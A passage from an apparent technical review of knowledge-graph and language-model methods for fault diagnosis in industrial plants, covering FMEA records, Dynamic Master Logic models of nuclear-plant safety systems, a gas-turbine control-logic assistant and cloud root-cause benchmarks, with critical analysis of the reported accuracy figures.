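FMEA tables can also stop too early in the causal chain. A table might explain a misaligned part by a misaligned pallet without adding that a worn stopper misplaced the pallet. Maintenance records often contain this extra step. Fujiu, Yasui and colleagues tested combining the two sources on two failures in *Description Method and Failure Ontology for Utilizing Maintenance Logs with FMEA* (2024). With FMEA alone, 50 suggestions covered about 16% and 9% of the causes that experts listed. Adding maintenance logs and an ontology of failures raised coverage to 58% and 45%. But the "logs" were causes that experts had listed for another line, rewritten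 in log format, so this experiment did not use observed failures either.

The 2025 study by Fujiu and colleagues used 168 records of real and realistic failures from a training line that assembles toy cars. It tested text retrieval with and without links from each record to a model of the line's functions, behaviour and structure. For a failure with few records and different wording, retrieval with the links covered five of the experts' eight causes, compared with three without them. For a failure with many similarly worded records, both methods performed about equally well. The links seem most useful when the wording doesn't match, though two failures are too few to be sure.

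Observed failures can be used to correct the tables over time. Okazaki and colleagues propose adding each confirmed cause to the graph after a repair and retraining the network periodically. The hospital study *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops* used just over 15 months of incident reports to identify 16 failure modes that the original analysis had missed.

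### Writing cause-and-effect tables from a graph

Engineers also use cause-and-effect tables to specify which alarm or shutdown should follow each fault. *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, from June 2026, generates these tables for a small plant that mixes and bottles liquids. As in the pressure-sensor study, the language model does not decide what causes what.

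Each row comes from a database query that starts from a safety action and follows links to the fault it addresses, then to the affected equipment, the symptom, the cause and the operating mode. A row might record that a partially open inlet valve makes a tank fill slowly and should trigger an alarm. GPT-4o mini then turns each row into a description for operators and a formal rule that software can process. Its instructions forbid it to invent equipment, equipment labels or thresholds.

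The queries produced 15 rows, covering all eight faults in the graph. Automated checks found that every rule had valid syntax and mentioned only items from the graph. They found no contradictory commands, redundant rules or rules that could never apply. The evaluation of the operator descriptions was only qualitative. It found no invented equipment, but it included no error rate or comparison with a table that engineers wrote by hand.

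A wrong rule could still pass the automated checks. Suppose a row requires pump P1 to stop when its outlet valve sticks closed, but the model writes P2. The syntax is valid, P2 exists, and the rule may not contradict any other. Software could catch this mistake by comparing the items in each rule with those in its row. That comparison would not catch a false link in the graph, because the row and the rule would then agree.

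Because the queries start from safety actions, a fault with no recorded action would produce no row. All eight faults in this plant had a recorded action, but in a larger plant engineers would need a second query that lists faults without one, since those are the gaps they most need to see.

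## Nuclear plant feedwater: a language model that calls logical reasoning tools

FMEA tables and past fault records cover only the faults that people have predicted or already encountered. A functional success model instead records what has to work for a system to do its job. If the system needs water from a pump, the model treats any fault that stops the pump as a loss of that water, even if nobody has seen the fault before. But the model can show only what the pump's failure affects, not why the pump failed.

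Marandi and colleagues turned a functional success model of a simplified auxiliary feedwater system into a knowledge graph. This emergency equipment sends water to the steam generators of a pressurised-water reactor when the normal supply fails. In their design, first released in May 2025, GPT-4o builds the graph from a written description of the system and later interprets engineers' questions, while ordinary software does the logical reasoning.

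### What the graph records

The graph follows Dynamic Master Logic, a modelling method that Hu and Modarres developed in the 1990s. It has five levels.

| Level | Number in the feedwater system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | Operate the auxiliary feedwater system safely and effectively |
| Function | 4 | Supply feedwater |
| Subfunction | 9 | Manage the water tanks |
| Component | 19 | One water tank |
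| Success condition | 39 | The tank's water level is suitable |

Logic gates join each element to the elements it depends on. An AND gate requires all of those elements to succeed, while an OR gate requires at least one. Managing the water tanks requires all three tanks, so it has an AND gate. Each tank needs a suitable water level and no excessive sediment. The graph has 33 gates, which is consistent with one for the goal and one for each function, subfunction and component.

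A plain topology link does not record whether losing one tank is enough to stop the water.

### Building the graph with three model calls

GPT-4o builds the graph in three steps. It first summarises the description and extracts the elements of each level, then converts them to JSON, and then writes the commands that create the graph in a database. After each step, another call to the model checks the output and sends it back for revision if it finds a problem. The first check looks for gaps, such as a vague goal or a missing success condition. The second covers formatting, nesting and the consistency of the gates, and the third covers the syntax of the database commands.

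These checks are better at catching incomplete or malformed output than false output. If the first step wrongly puts the three tanks under an OR gate, the summary is still complete, the JSON is still consistent and the commands still run. Catching the mistake would require comparing each gate with the original description.

### How a failure spreads upwards

One of the two reasoning tools estimates how the condition of the components affects the levels above them. A component can be in one of several states, such as operational, degraded or failed. For each success condition j, the software weights the chance of success in each state i by the probability that the component is in that state:

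P(success j | data) = Σᵢ P(success j | state i) × P(state i | data)

Suppose that, based on the data, a tank has a 0.06 probability of being operational, 0.08 of being degraded and 0.86 of having failed. If an operational tank always has enough water, a degraded one has enough half the time and a failed one never does, the probability that the tank has enough water is 0.06 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.86 × 0 = 0.10.

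The software then combines the probabilities at each gate, level by level, up to the goal:

AND: P = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₙ)

For the three tanks, the choice of gate makes an enormous difference.

| Condition of the tanks | AND gate (correct) | OR gate (extraction error) |
|---|---|---|
| All three at 0.95 | 0.857 | 0.9999 |
| Two at 0.95, one at 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.998 |

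The tool reports every element whose probability falls below a preset threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and the correct gate, it reports that the tanks can no longer perform their function. With the wrong gate, the probability barely changes, so the tool does not report the failure. The language model's explanation would then agree fully with the graph but wrongly state that the water supply is safe.

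The opposite error produces a false alarm. Suppose either of two pumps can deliver the water, and one pump's probability of working falls from 0.95 to 0.10 while the other's stays at 0.95. The correct OR gate gives 0.955 for the system, but an AND gate gives 0.095, so operators might start an urgent repair on a system that still works.

The threshold can also cause false alarms when the graph is right. The probability under an AND gate shrinks as components are added, so 14 healthy components at 0.95 each give only 0.49. A threshold of 0.5 would then flag the function even though nothing has failed.

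### Finding what a function needs

The second tool searches downwards for sets of components that are sufficient for a function. At an OR gate it lists the alternatives separately, and at an AND gate it combines one option from each branch. If a function needs all three tanks (T1, T2 and T3) and either a motor-driven pump M or a turbine-driven pump D, there are two such sets:

{T1, T2, T3, M} and {T1, T2, T3, D}

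An engineer can use these sets to diagnose a failure. If the function has failed, at least one component in each set must have failed, so the simplest explanations are a single failed tank or the failure of both pumps. The engineer has to infer this, because the tool returns only the sets. If the graph wrongly had an OR gate for the tanks, the search would return six sets, each with one tank and one pump, and a single failed tank would no longer appear to explain the failure.

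The number of sets can grow quickly. Ten branches under an AND gate, with two options each, produce 1,024 combinations, too many for an engineer to read during an incident.

Neither tool works back from a sensor reading to its likely cause, unlike the trace from the tank sensor L1 to the supply E1. The upward calculation needs the state of each component as an input, so part of the diagnosis has to happen before it runs. Marandi and colleagues suggest obtaining these states from expert judgement, reliability reports or machine-learning models trained on sensor data, but they tested none of these sources. Nuclear Engineering International's *LLMs and fault diagnosis* describes a design that uses a separate diagnostic program, PRO-AID, for this job. The language model interprets PRO-AID's results for the operator and can also query a graph of plant knowledge.

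### Leaving the logic to software

There is good evidence that older language models should not do this kind of logic themselves. In *Are Diagnostic Concepts Within the Reach of LLMs?*, Sztyber-Betley, Chanthery and colleagues asked OpenAI models to diagnose 23 arithmetic and logic circuits. One task was finding the smallest sets of faulty components that could explain the measurements, which is similar to working out which failed tanks or pumps would break every set. The best model on this task, o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.784, even though it was given correct results from the previous step, and scores fell as the circuits became more complex. GPT-4o, the model in the feedwater system, scored close to zero on unseen circuits in an initial trial. Newer models would probably do much better, but ordinary software can solve such problems exactly and gives the same answer every time.

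In the feedwater system, the language model therefore only has to make the right tool call, except for explanatory questions, such as how a subfunction relates to a function, where it has to write a correct database query. Marandi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on questions paired with the correct calls, then tested it on 60 questions in each of five runs. The second and third columns show averages per run.

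| Type of question (20 each) | Correctly classified | Correct inputs or query | Correct inputs among classified questions | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of a failure (upward) | 19.8 | 19.2 | 97% | 96% |
| Requirements for a function (downward) | 19.6 | 19.6 | 100% | 98% |
| Explanatory | 20.0 | 19.2 | 96% | 96% |

The model made about two mistakes per run of 60 questions, a good result given the varied phrasing engineers might use. But the test checked only whether the model made the right request. If an engineer asks about a failed tank and the model requests the upward calculation for that tank, the request counts as correct even if a wrong gate makes the result useless. The questions were also typical of experts, and Marandi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous wording could cause more errors. Fu and Gabriel's power-plant assistant avoids some of this risk by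 using fixed query plans instead of an agent that chooses freely.

### How often the graph is right

To test the construction step, Marandi and colleagues built the graph five times from the same description and checked each version by hand. On average, 18.2 of the 19 components (95.8%) and 30.8 of the 33 gates (93.3%) were correct. Accuracy was about 95% for functions, subfunctions and success conditions. For the four main functions, that means one error across the five runs.

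In every category, the average numbers of correct and hallucinated elements add up to the true total. A reviewer who only counted the gates would therefore often find the expected number and could miss that two were false.

An accuracy of 93.3% per gate sounds high, but one wrong gate can change a diagnosis. If errors were independent and equally likely at every gate, the probability of a graph with all 33 gates correct would be

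0.933³³ ≈ 0.10

Only about one run in ten would produce a fully correct set, assuming that errors are independent, which is a simplification. More runs will be fully correct if errors cluster in a few bad runs, and none will be if one unclear sentence in the description causes the same error every time. The published average and standard deviation are not enough to determine whether any of the five runs got every gate right.

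Missing elements can cause errors as serious as those from wrong gates, and Marandi and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy figures do not capture the effect of omitting an important node. If extraction left out the third tank, the other two would give 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.903, no matter how far the third tank's level fell. The researchers recommend that experts review and correct every generated graph.

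The study included no real or simulated faults, so it does not measure how often the complete system would reach the right diagnosis. It also did not compare the system with the same language model without the graph. Marandi and colleagues argue that giving the model the whole description as text would make consistent reasoning harder and increase hallucinations, but they did not test this. The comparison would have been practical, since a description of only 19 components might well have fitted in a prompt. They also left larger systems to later work.

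### Building a larger model with retrieval

Marandi, Hu and Modarres addressed the question of size in their next study, *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (August 2026). They modelled the low-pressure coolant injection system of Millstone Point Unit 1, a decommissioned boiling-water reactor. This system cools the core after a serious leak and has two redundant halves joined by a connecting line. The published scores imply that it has about 120 components, roughly six times as many as in the feedwater study.

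The documentation was too long for GPT-4o to process at once, so the new method builds the graph one level at a time. It first standardises component names and splits the text into passages of up to 1,500 characters. To find the components of a subfunction, for instance, software retrieves the ten passages most similar to a query that contains the subfunction and a definition of a component. GPT-4o then extracts components and gates from those passages. Ordinary code checks the format and identifiers and adds valid elements to the model. It also converts the finished model into database commands, which GPT-4o did in the earlier system.

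The new graphs can also place one gate inside another. Suppose water must pass through at least one of two heat-exchanger legs, and each leg needs an inlet valve, an exchanger and an outlet valve:

(inlet 1 AND exchanger 1 AND outlet 1) OR (inlet 2 AND exchanger 2 AND outlet 2)

If every part has a success probability of 0.95, the success probability is 0.857 for each leg and 0.980 for the pair. A single AND gate over all six parts would give 0.735 because it treats one stuck valve as a total loss, while a single OR gate would give almost 1 because it treats one working valve as enough. The earlier method could represent this arrangement only by adding a separate subfunction for each leg.

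### Gate errors in the larger model

Across five runs, the method found every goal, function and subfunction, 97.5 to 99.2% of the components, and 95.1 to 97.8% of the links between subfunctions and components. These results are better than the first study's, and the system was much larger, but the two studies used different scoring methods, so the comparison is only a rough one.

The gates remain the weak point. Accuracy for gates between subfunctions and components ranged from 88.9 to 96.3%, which fits one to three errors among about 27 gates in each run. Marandi and colleagues also write that all gates between functions and subfunctions were correct, but their detailed results show 88.9% accuracy at that level in the second run. No run produced a graph with every gate right, so the concern raised by the feedwater figures remains.

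*LLM-Based Retrieval-Augmented Construction of Dynamic Master Logic Models for System Diagnostics* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2026), a conference paper on the same reactor system, explains that gates are harder to extract because the model must both find the elements and determine how they work together. A sentence that lists two pumps may not state whether the plant needs both. The subfunction gates are the best place for an expert with limited time to start a review, since there are few of them and most of the gate errors occurred there.

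To compare whole graphs, Marandi and colleagues introduced an integrity score:

score = 100 × F × exp(−E / (N × S))

F is a weighted average of how well the graph matches a hand-built reference at each level, with missing elements counting more than extra ones. E is a penalty for structural errors such as missing links and wrong gates, N is the number of nodes and links in the reference, and S is a constant that controls the penalty's severity.

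The score averaged 90.38 when GPT-4o expanded one element per call and 86.35 when it expanded 15. Smaller batches seem to help but require more calls, about 158 for one element at a time compared with 32 for batches of five, which scored 88.98. The absolute values mean little, and a score of 90 does not mean that 90% of diagnoses would be right. For batches of five, raising S from 0.4 to 0.6 lifted the score from 86.52 to 90.65, about as much as the difference between the smallest and largest batches.

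### Failures that share a cause

The rules for AND and OR gates assume that components fail independently. If two pumps can replace each other and each has a 5% chance of failure, the rules give a 0.25% chance that both fail. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as a maintenance error on both, the chance rises to about 0.7%. Marandi and colleagues add a written warning when identical components appear in alternative success paths, but the warning does not change the calculated probability.

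A component that supports several subfunctions can cause a similar error. Suppose two subfunctions are alternatives, both need the same valve, and everything else works. If the valve has a success probability of 0.90, the pair also has a success probability of 0.90, but the OR rule gives 0.99 because it treats the valve as two independent valves. The larger model must contain such shared components, because its scores imply about 120 components but more than 180 links between components and subfunctions.

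Marandi and colleagues argue that the upward calculation already reflects shared causes through the states assigned to the components. This holds when the states are certain. For example, if the valve is known to have failed, the calculation correctly gives zero for both subfunctions. When the states are uncertain, as they usually are early in an incident, the calculation can overestimate how likely redundant equipment is to work.

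### Evidence still missing

The August study measures how closely a graph matches the reference, not whether the two lead to the same conclusions. Marandi and colleagues acknowledge this and propose comparing the success paths that each graph produces, which would show which gate errors matter. For example, an error at a gate with only one element below it changes nothing, but an error at the three-tank gate changes every path through it.

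They also tested only one system and one language model, and did not measure what each part of the method contributes. They estimate that building a model takes days instead of several months, based on limited experience rather than a controlled comparison. Hu is the chief executive of DML Inc., a company named after the modelling method, which is another reason to want an independent measurement.

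The same three researchers, Hu, Marandi and Modarres, also tested Dynamic Master Logic on faults in a semiconductor case study. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.59 for conventional monitoring, and a fall in detection time from 7.4 to 1.2 hours. The logic model controls the process and calls a language model only to interpret material such as technicians' notes. Experts defined the links by hand, so the result supports the modelling method but does not show how well a graph extracted by GPT-4o would diagnose faults.

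## Gas power plants: lessons from a deployed control-logic assistant

In both of Marandi and colleagues' studies, a language model had to work out a plant's logic from prose, and it got some of the gates wrong. Part of that logic already exists in exact form in the program that the plant's controllers run. Fu and Gabriel, of the turbine maker GE Vernova, turned this program into a knowledge graph, and engineers at two gas power plants now use it to investigate trips and alarms. Their November 2026 paper also describes two earlier prototypes and why they abandoned them.

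### How an engineer traces a trip

A gas turbine's controller repeats its whole program every few tens of milliseconds. The program consists of function blocks, small units that each do one job, such as comparing two numbers, running a timer or evaluating a logical expression. Each block has named inputs and outputs, called pins. Signals carry values from one block's output pins to other blocks' input pins, so the program is already a network.

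The controller trips the turbine when a protective signal turns true. In *Gas Turbine control*, a thread on an engineers' forum, a field engineer explains that fuel reaches a GE turbine only while certain solenoids have power, and that a trip removes that power.

To find out why a trip occurred, an engineer starts at the protection signal, finds the block that produces it, looks up that block's inputs and repeats the process for each one. This can take even a senior engineer hours. In another thread, *When Will 88CR start?*, a specialist advises a beginner to write out each rung of the logic as a sentence until reading it becomes automatic.

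Fu and Gabriel give the example of a signal named L86CBPS_F_A, which turns true when a compressor bleed valve is not in the position the controller has commanded. Two blocks merely copy the value from one signal to the next. A third, RUNG_29, calculates it:

(A OR D) AND (NOT B) AND C

A is true when the valve is out of position, and D is the block's own previous output. B and C come from the signals L14HS and L14HT. L14HS is the operating-speed signal, according to *Getting a better understanding of gas turbine control*. On one turbine, L14HT turns true above 8.4% of full speed and false again below 3.2%, according to the reply to Neo in *When Will 88CR start?*. If the names mean the same here, the block behaves as follows.

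| Situation | A: valve out of position | D: previous output | B: at operating speed | C: shaft turning | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve sticks during start-up | true | false | false | true | true |
| Valve then moves into position | false | true | false | true | true |
| Valve sticks at operating speed | true | false | true | true | false |
| Valve sticks at standstill | true | false | false | false | false |

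The second row can mislead an engineer. Because the block feeds its output back into itself, the signal stays true after the valve has moved. The present values show the valve where it should be, so the engineer needs a recording from the time of the trip to see that A came first.

### A vision model reads the printout

The first prototype started from the document engineers usually exchange, a 6,979-page PDF of the control logic. Software turned each page into an image, and a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, listed the page's blocks, signals, connections and equations. Processing the whole document with Qwen 3.5-397B-A17B took 3.1 hours on four H200 graphics processors and cost about $124. Fu and Gabriel also tried Gemini 3.1 Pro on a sample.

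| Share of the model's output that was correct | Qwen, 100 pages | Qwen, all pages | Gemini, same 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Signals | 31% | 33% | 34% |
| Connections | 41% | 51% | 24% |
| Equations | 75% | 36% | 4% |

About half of the connections Qwen reported across the full document were therefore false, even though the scoring ignored errors in pin names. The number of real connections it missed is unknown. In the bleed-valve example, six links separate the trip signal from the valve's position input. If false links were spread at random, all six links in a path of that length in the extracted graph would be real only about 2% of the time (0.51⁶).

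The document caused much of the trouble. Sixty-five percent of its pages had no diagram, but the model reported blocks and signals from them anyway. Labels in the printout did not always match the controller's internal names, so the model could read a label correctly and still record the wrong signal. Many connections also continued on another page, and a model that sees one page at a time cannot follow them. In *GE 9E Mk Vie Overspeed Protection explanation*, an engineer calls such printouts very difficult to read and warns that a block may not use every signal name printed on it.

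Output from single pages had looked plausible enough for the team to continue, and the table suggests why. Nearly all the blocks, which are the easiest items to check on a page, were real, and most of the equations in the 100-page sample were right. A reviewer with only one page could not check the internal names or see where a connection continued.

The model sometimes made small textual mistakes that were serious for diagnosis, such as leaving out a negation. Without the NOT, RUNG_29 would be true only at operating speed, when the real block's output is always false.

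### The export that replaced the printout

After this failure, Fu and Gabriel asked controls engineers where the document came from. The engineering tool behind it, ToolboxST, could also export the program as a table, the Block Pin Report. Engineers did not normally exchange this file, and the project team had not known about it. Each row describes one pin on one block. In simplified form, some of the rows for RUNG_29 would be:

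| Pin | Usage | Connection | What the software stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Input | 90CB1.POS_CV_DH | A link from this signal to RUNG_29 |
| D | Input | L86CB1PS_F | A link from this signal to RUNG_29 |
| Equation | Constant | (A+D)*~B*C | The expression, as a property of RUNG_29 |
| Output | Output | L86CB1PS_F | A link from RUNG_29 to this signal |

Ordinary code reads the file in one pass, without a language model. For one gas turbine controller, it turned 168,220 rows into a graph of 58,644 nodes in under 10 seconds. Processing all seven controllers at the site took under 30 seconds on a laptop and produced 221,406 nodes.

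The vision model and the code had different inputs, and the vision model's task was harder, so their results are not directly comparable. The lesson Fu and Gabriel draw is to find out, before choosing a model, which system produced the document and whether that system can export the data directly.

Older plants may have only drawings. Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on two piping and instrumentation diagrams. When it read a drawing in a single step, it found 78 to 86% of the items but only 56 to 59% of the connections. *FlowExtract* (2026) describes a similar weakness with flowcharts, where vision-language models interpret the content well but handle complex connections poorly.

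Zhu and colleagues got better results by splitting the task. One copy of the model only listed the items' names, and a second inferred the connections from those names, a short description of the process and a document of general design rules. The description and rules raised the share of correct connections to 74 to 81%, from 38 to 50% without them.

But the second copy never saw the drawing, so it could only connect the items the way they are connected in a typical plant. It would probably miss an unusual bypass between two lines, and a technician needs the graph most for local facts like that. A specialised neural network may be a better choice for such drawings. *FlowExtract* cites a network trained to find symbols and connections together, which detected connections over 25% better than systems that handle the two steps separately.

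### Fixed plans instead of an agent

In the second prototype, the graph was sound, but a language model planned the search. It could look up blocks and signals, trace paths or write its own database queries, and it decided when to stop. Fu and Gabriel realised that they could list the useful operations in advance, and they wrote a fixed procedure for each. The eight operations covered inspecting a block or signal, finding a signal's producers and consumers, tracing upstream and downstream, finding paths between two points, and retrieving the surrounding part of the graph.

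They compared the designs on 40 questions, five from each of eight templates, and ran each question three times. Both designs used the same graph, the same fairly small local model (Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B) and the same instructions for writing the answer.

| | Agent | Fixed plans |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correctness score | 85% | 94% |
| Median response time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Time within which 95% of responses arrived | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
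| Mean tokens per question | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Mean database requests per question | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Overlap between repeated runs | 0.61 | 1.0 |

Another language model graded each answer, so 94% is the average grade, not the share of fully correct answers. The overlap is the number of nodes that both runs retrieved, divided by the number that either retrieved. At 0.61, two runs that each retrieve 50 nodes have about 38 in common, so an engineer who asked the agent the same question twice could get noticeably different evidence. The agent made from 0 to 31 graph requests per question, which means it sometimes answered without consulting the graph.

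A fixed plan with a programming error would also return the same wrong nodes every time, but a repeatable error is much easier to find and correct.

Fixed procedures can fail when people ask new kinds of question. In *Beyond Vector Similarity* (2026), Chethan of Siemens tested this on a 46-node graph of an invented aircraft supply chain. Procedures written for 11 known questions scored an F1 of 0.574 on those but only 0.379 on 12 new ones. A language model that planned its own sequence of nine graph operations scored 0.557 on the known questions and 0.700 on the new ones. The fixed procedures scored zero on three of the new questions, including one that combined two kinds of request. The graph is small and the scoring penalises some complete answers, but the gap on the new questions is large enough to take seriously.

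The choice of model also affects how well graph search works. *RLM-on-KG* (2026) compared searches steered by a language model with searches steered by simple rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 3.60 percentage points higher than the rules, while a small Gemma model scored 0.78 points lower. A stronger model might therefore have made Fu and Gabriel's agent more competitive, though the plants' hardware limits which models they can run.

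They also left some intermediate designs untested. One is to have the model plan all its tool calls at once. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), this matched step-by-step planning in accuracy and used fewer tokens, partly because step-by-step planners often repeated calls after a failure. Another is to give the agent fewer tools. *GraphSeek* (2026) reports that removing redundant tools made an agent faster and appeared to improve its choices. An agent that could use only the eight operations, and could not write database queries, would have been a closer rival to the fixed plans.

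The deployed assistant's eight operations can answer many questions about a single trip, but none compares two traces, which is how the supply E1 was singled out in the small installation at the start. An engineer would have to request each trace separately and look for common signals by hand.

### How the deployed assistant handles a question

Software first checks each question for familiar phrases such as "what drives". If it recognises one, it selects the operation without a language model. Otherwise, the model chooses one of the eight operations or marks the question as unsupported. Software then finds the named components in the graph and runs the fixed plan, and the model explains the result. A question therefore needs at most two model calls, however long the trace is.

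The option to abstain is important because without it, the classifier would send every request to the closest-matching operation. An engineer who asked whether a valve was likely to fail next month might then get a list of the signals connected to it, which would be accurate but wouldn't answer the question.

If a component isn't in the graph, the search stops and reports that it is missing. If several blocks share a name, such as RUNG_1, the user has to choose between them. Each choice leads to exactly one block because the graph identifies blocks by the combination of controller, program, task and name.

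A trace is also limited to 10 links and 150 nodes, and it continues from no more than eight nodes at a time. A path between two points can have at most 16 links. These limits keep response times predictable on the single server at each site, but they can cut off a real cause. Each step from one signal to the next uses two links, so a trace covers at most five steps, and the bleed-valve example needs three to reach the valve's position input. The software records when a limit has shortened a result, and an engineer who sees that warning can start a new trace from the last signal.

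When engineers change the control program, the team rebuilds the graph from a new export and gives it a new version, so the graph never mixes old and new logic. The assistant can read alarms and stored measurements but cannot send commands to the plant. Both precautions fit the advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in several countries. The guidance covers AI in systems that control physical equipment, and the risks it lists include process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes.

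### From possible conditions to the actual one

Because the graph shows only which conditions could have caused a trip, Fu and Gabriel combine it with measurements from the event. As an example, they replayed a real bleed-valve trip from October 2025. The graph linked the trip signal to RUNG_29 and the valve's position input. A separate program then checked the stored measurements. The commanded position had fallen from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97, so Fu and Gabriel concluded that the valve had not moved.

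This explanation of the trip is convincing, but it doesn't identify what needs repair. The valve might have jammed, or its actuator might have lost power. A frozen position sensor would produce the same readings even if the valve had moved. The control program doesn't describe pipes, cables or mechanical parts, so the graph cannot help choose between these causes. A technician has to inspect the valve, or the plant needs a second graph that records physical connections.

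Some trips may not begin in the visible program. The reply to Neo describes four ways an older GE control system can trip a turbine. Emergency overspeed protection and seven special trip inputs work partly through firmware, which engineers cannot view in the programming tool. If a newer plant has similar protections outside the export, a trace could miss them. The engineer adds that some colleagues copy the special inputs into the visible program to see which one caused a trip.

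The language model can also misdescribe correct evidence. The assistant's published answer about the bleed valve gives a sound path and equation, but it describes L14HT as a "high-temperature condition", while the forum's engineers use that name for a shaft-speed signal. It also describes a group of signals beginning with TNK14 as tank level and pressure indicators, but on Neo's turbine TNK14HT1 and TNK14HT2 are the speed thresholds of 8.4% and 3.2%. Names can vary between sites, but these descriptions are very probably guesses based on the letters in the names.

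An engineer who believed the answer might look for an overheated part or a faulty tank sensor when the equation depends on shaft speed. An easy fix would be to store a list of signal names and their meanings in the graph and supply it with each trace.

The model also has to interpret the equations, whereas Marandi and colleagues leave logic gates to ordinary software. Fu and Gabriel considered storing each equation as links between pins, which would let software follow the logic inside a block, but decided against it because it doubled the length of every path. Software could still evaluate the stored equations directly. With the values of A, B, C and D at the time of the trip, it could calculate RUNG_29's output and highlight the inputs that made it true.

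### What the benchmark leaves untested

All 40 questions came from one neighbourhood of 6,860 nodes around the bleed-valve alarm, about 12% of one controller's graph. Every question fitted a supported operation. The results therefore don't show how often the assistant correctly declines an unsupported request, asks for clarification when a name is ambiguous, or understands an engineer's own phrasing.

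Software produced the reference answers from the same graph that both designs searched, so a wrong link in the graph would cause the same error in the reference and the assistant's answer. No engineer marked the answers independently, and the language model that judged them may have missed mistakes like the one about temperature.

Most importantly, the benchmark questions were about what was connected to what, not about the cause of a fault. Correct answers to them are useful but are not a diagnosis. The benchmark also did not include a run without the graph, although the model could hardly have known a particular plant's connections from memory. The October 2025 trip is the only published field example. The plants do not allow usage data to leave the site, so Fu and Gabriel do not report whether operator response times or plant availability changed.

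GE Vernova also makes the Mark VIe, the control system whose export format the assistant depends on. The researchers therefore had access to engineers who knew about the export, but also had a commercial interest in the result. The code and the control logic are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

The graph may be less informative for other makers' equipment. The field engineer in Neo's thread says most other control systems draw blocks as empty rectangles and describe the internal logic only in a manual. *Spec2Control* (2025), a study of control software from ABB, reports that major blocks in its libraries often have more than 50 inputs and outputs. If the export lists these but not the logic between them, tracing backward through one block could add dozens of possible causes that the graph couldn't narrow down.

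## Cloud software: wrong diagnoses despite a correct system graph

Cloud software provides the largest tests of whether a language model with a correct graph can find the cause of a fault, a task Fu and Gabriel's benchmark did not include. Many online services consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. Researchers can run a demonstration web shop, break one service on purpose, record the effects and publish the data. Riddell and colleagues could therefore run 48,000 diagnoses of faults whose causes were known, while Ouarrad and colleagues had 13 recordings.

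Cloud systems are monitored more densely than industrial plants, because each program can report metrics (numbers such as memory use), logs (text messages) and traces (records of a request's route through the services). Their connections also change faster, as programs restart or move to other computers. There is no physical process to delay symptoms, as there is when a tank's reserve hides a stopped pump for an hour. The results below are therefore poor estimates of accuracy on machinery, but they are more useful for showing how a language model can misdiagnose a fault even when the graph is correct.

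### One graph, six models and three workflows

Riddell and colleagues built their graphs by hand from architecture documents and configuration files. The nodes are services, running copies of services, databases, caches and host computers. Typed links record which program calls which, how data flow and which host each program runs on. Ordinary statistical software turned raw telemetry into alerts, for example when a metric moved more than three standard deviations from its mean. The models therefore only had to explain the alerts, not detect anything themselves.

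The faults came from two public datasets. GAIA supplied 152 faults of five types in a system with 24 entities. OpenRCA, a benchmark for root-cause diagnosis in software, supplied 148 faults of 15 types in a web shop with 60 entities, so its faults are much harder to diagnose.

The six open-weight models had between 3 and 104 billion parameters. Riddell and colleagues chose models that a company could run on its own computers, a requirement that many plants share. They compared three workflows:

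- **All at once:** the model receives the alerts and the whole graph as text, and answers in one pass.
- **Stepwise:** the model makes a tool call, reads the result and decides what to do next. The tools can return an entity's neighbours or list every path between two entities.
- **Planning:** the model first writes a plan, then carries it out with the same tools and adjusts it along the way.

Each answer contained three ranked hypotheses, and each hypothesis named a location, a fault type and a propagation path. Location accuracy and type accuracy measure whether the named location and fault type match the known fault. Hypothesis accuracy requires both to be right. Path validity requires only that every link in the proposed path exists in the graph. All four measures can be calculated for the top-ranked hypothesis alone or for the best of the three.

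### Valid paths to the wrong cause

The table shows how often at least one of the three hypotheses met each standard. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and this version of Qwen 3 has 32 billion.

| Dataset, model and workflow | Valid path | Right location | Right type | Right location and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Llama 3.3, all at once | 61% | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| GAIA, Llama 3.3, planning | 78% | 46% | 60% | 29% |
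| GAIA, Qwen 3, all at once | 29% | 52% | 51% | 36% |
| GAIA, random guessing | – | 30% | 60% | 6% |
| OpenRCA, Llama 3.3, all at once | 45% | 16% | 24% | 2.0% |
| OpenRCA, Llama 3.3, stepwise | 73% | 14% | 17% | 1.7% |
| OpenRCA, Qwen 3, stepwise | 30% | 24% | 25% | 8.8% |
| OpenRCA, random guessing | – | 5% | 20% | 0.4% |

On GAIA, Llama 3.3 with planning gave a valid path in 78% of cases but the right location and type in only 29%. On OpenRCA, stepwise tool calls produced a valid path in 73% of cases and a correct hypothesis in 1.7%. Exploring the graph with tools produced valid paths more often than reading the whole graph at once, but it did not improve the diagnoses.

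For example, suppose supply E1 has failed in the small installation with pump P1 and tank sensor L1, but the model identifies the pump as the cause. It can give the path P1 → V1 → T1 → L1, whose links are all in the graph. It could also name the valve or the tank and give a valid path from there. The graph contains every route a fault could take to the sensor, so all these paths pass a validity check.

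Valid paths are even easier to find in a cloud graph. Riddell and colleagues' graph records both that a program runs on a host and that the host runs the program, so any two programs on the same host are connected by a valid path through it, even if neither ever affected the other. One of the tools lists every path between two named entities, so a model can choose a root cause first and then request a path from it to the alert.

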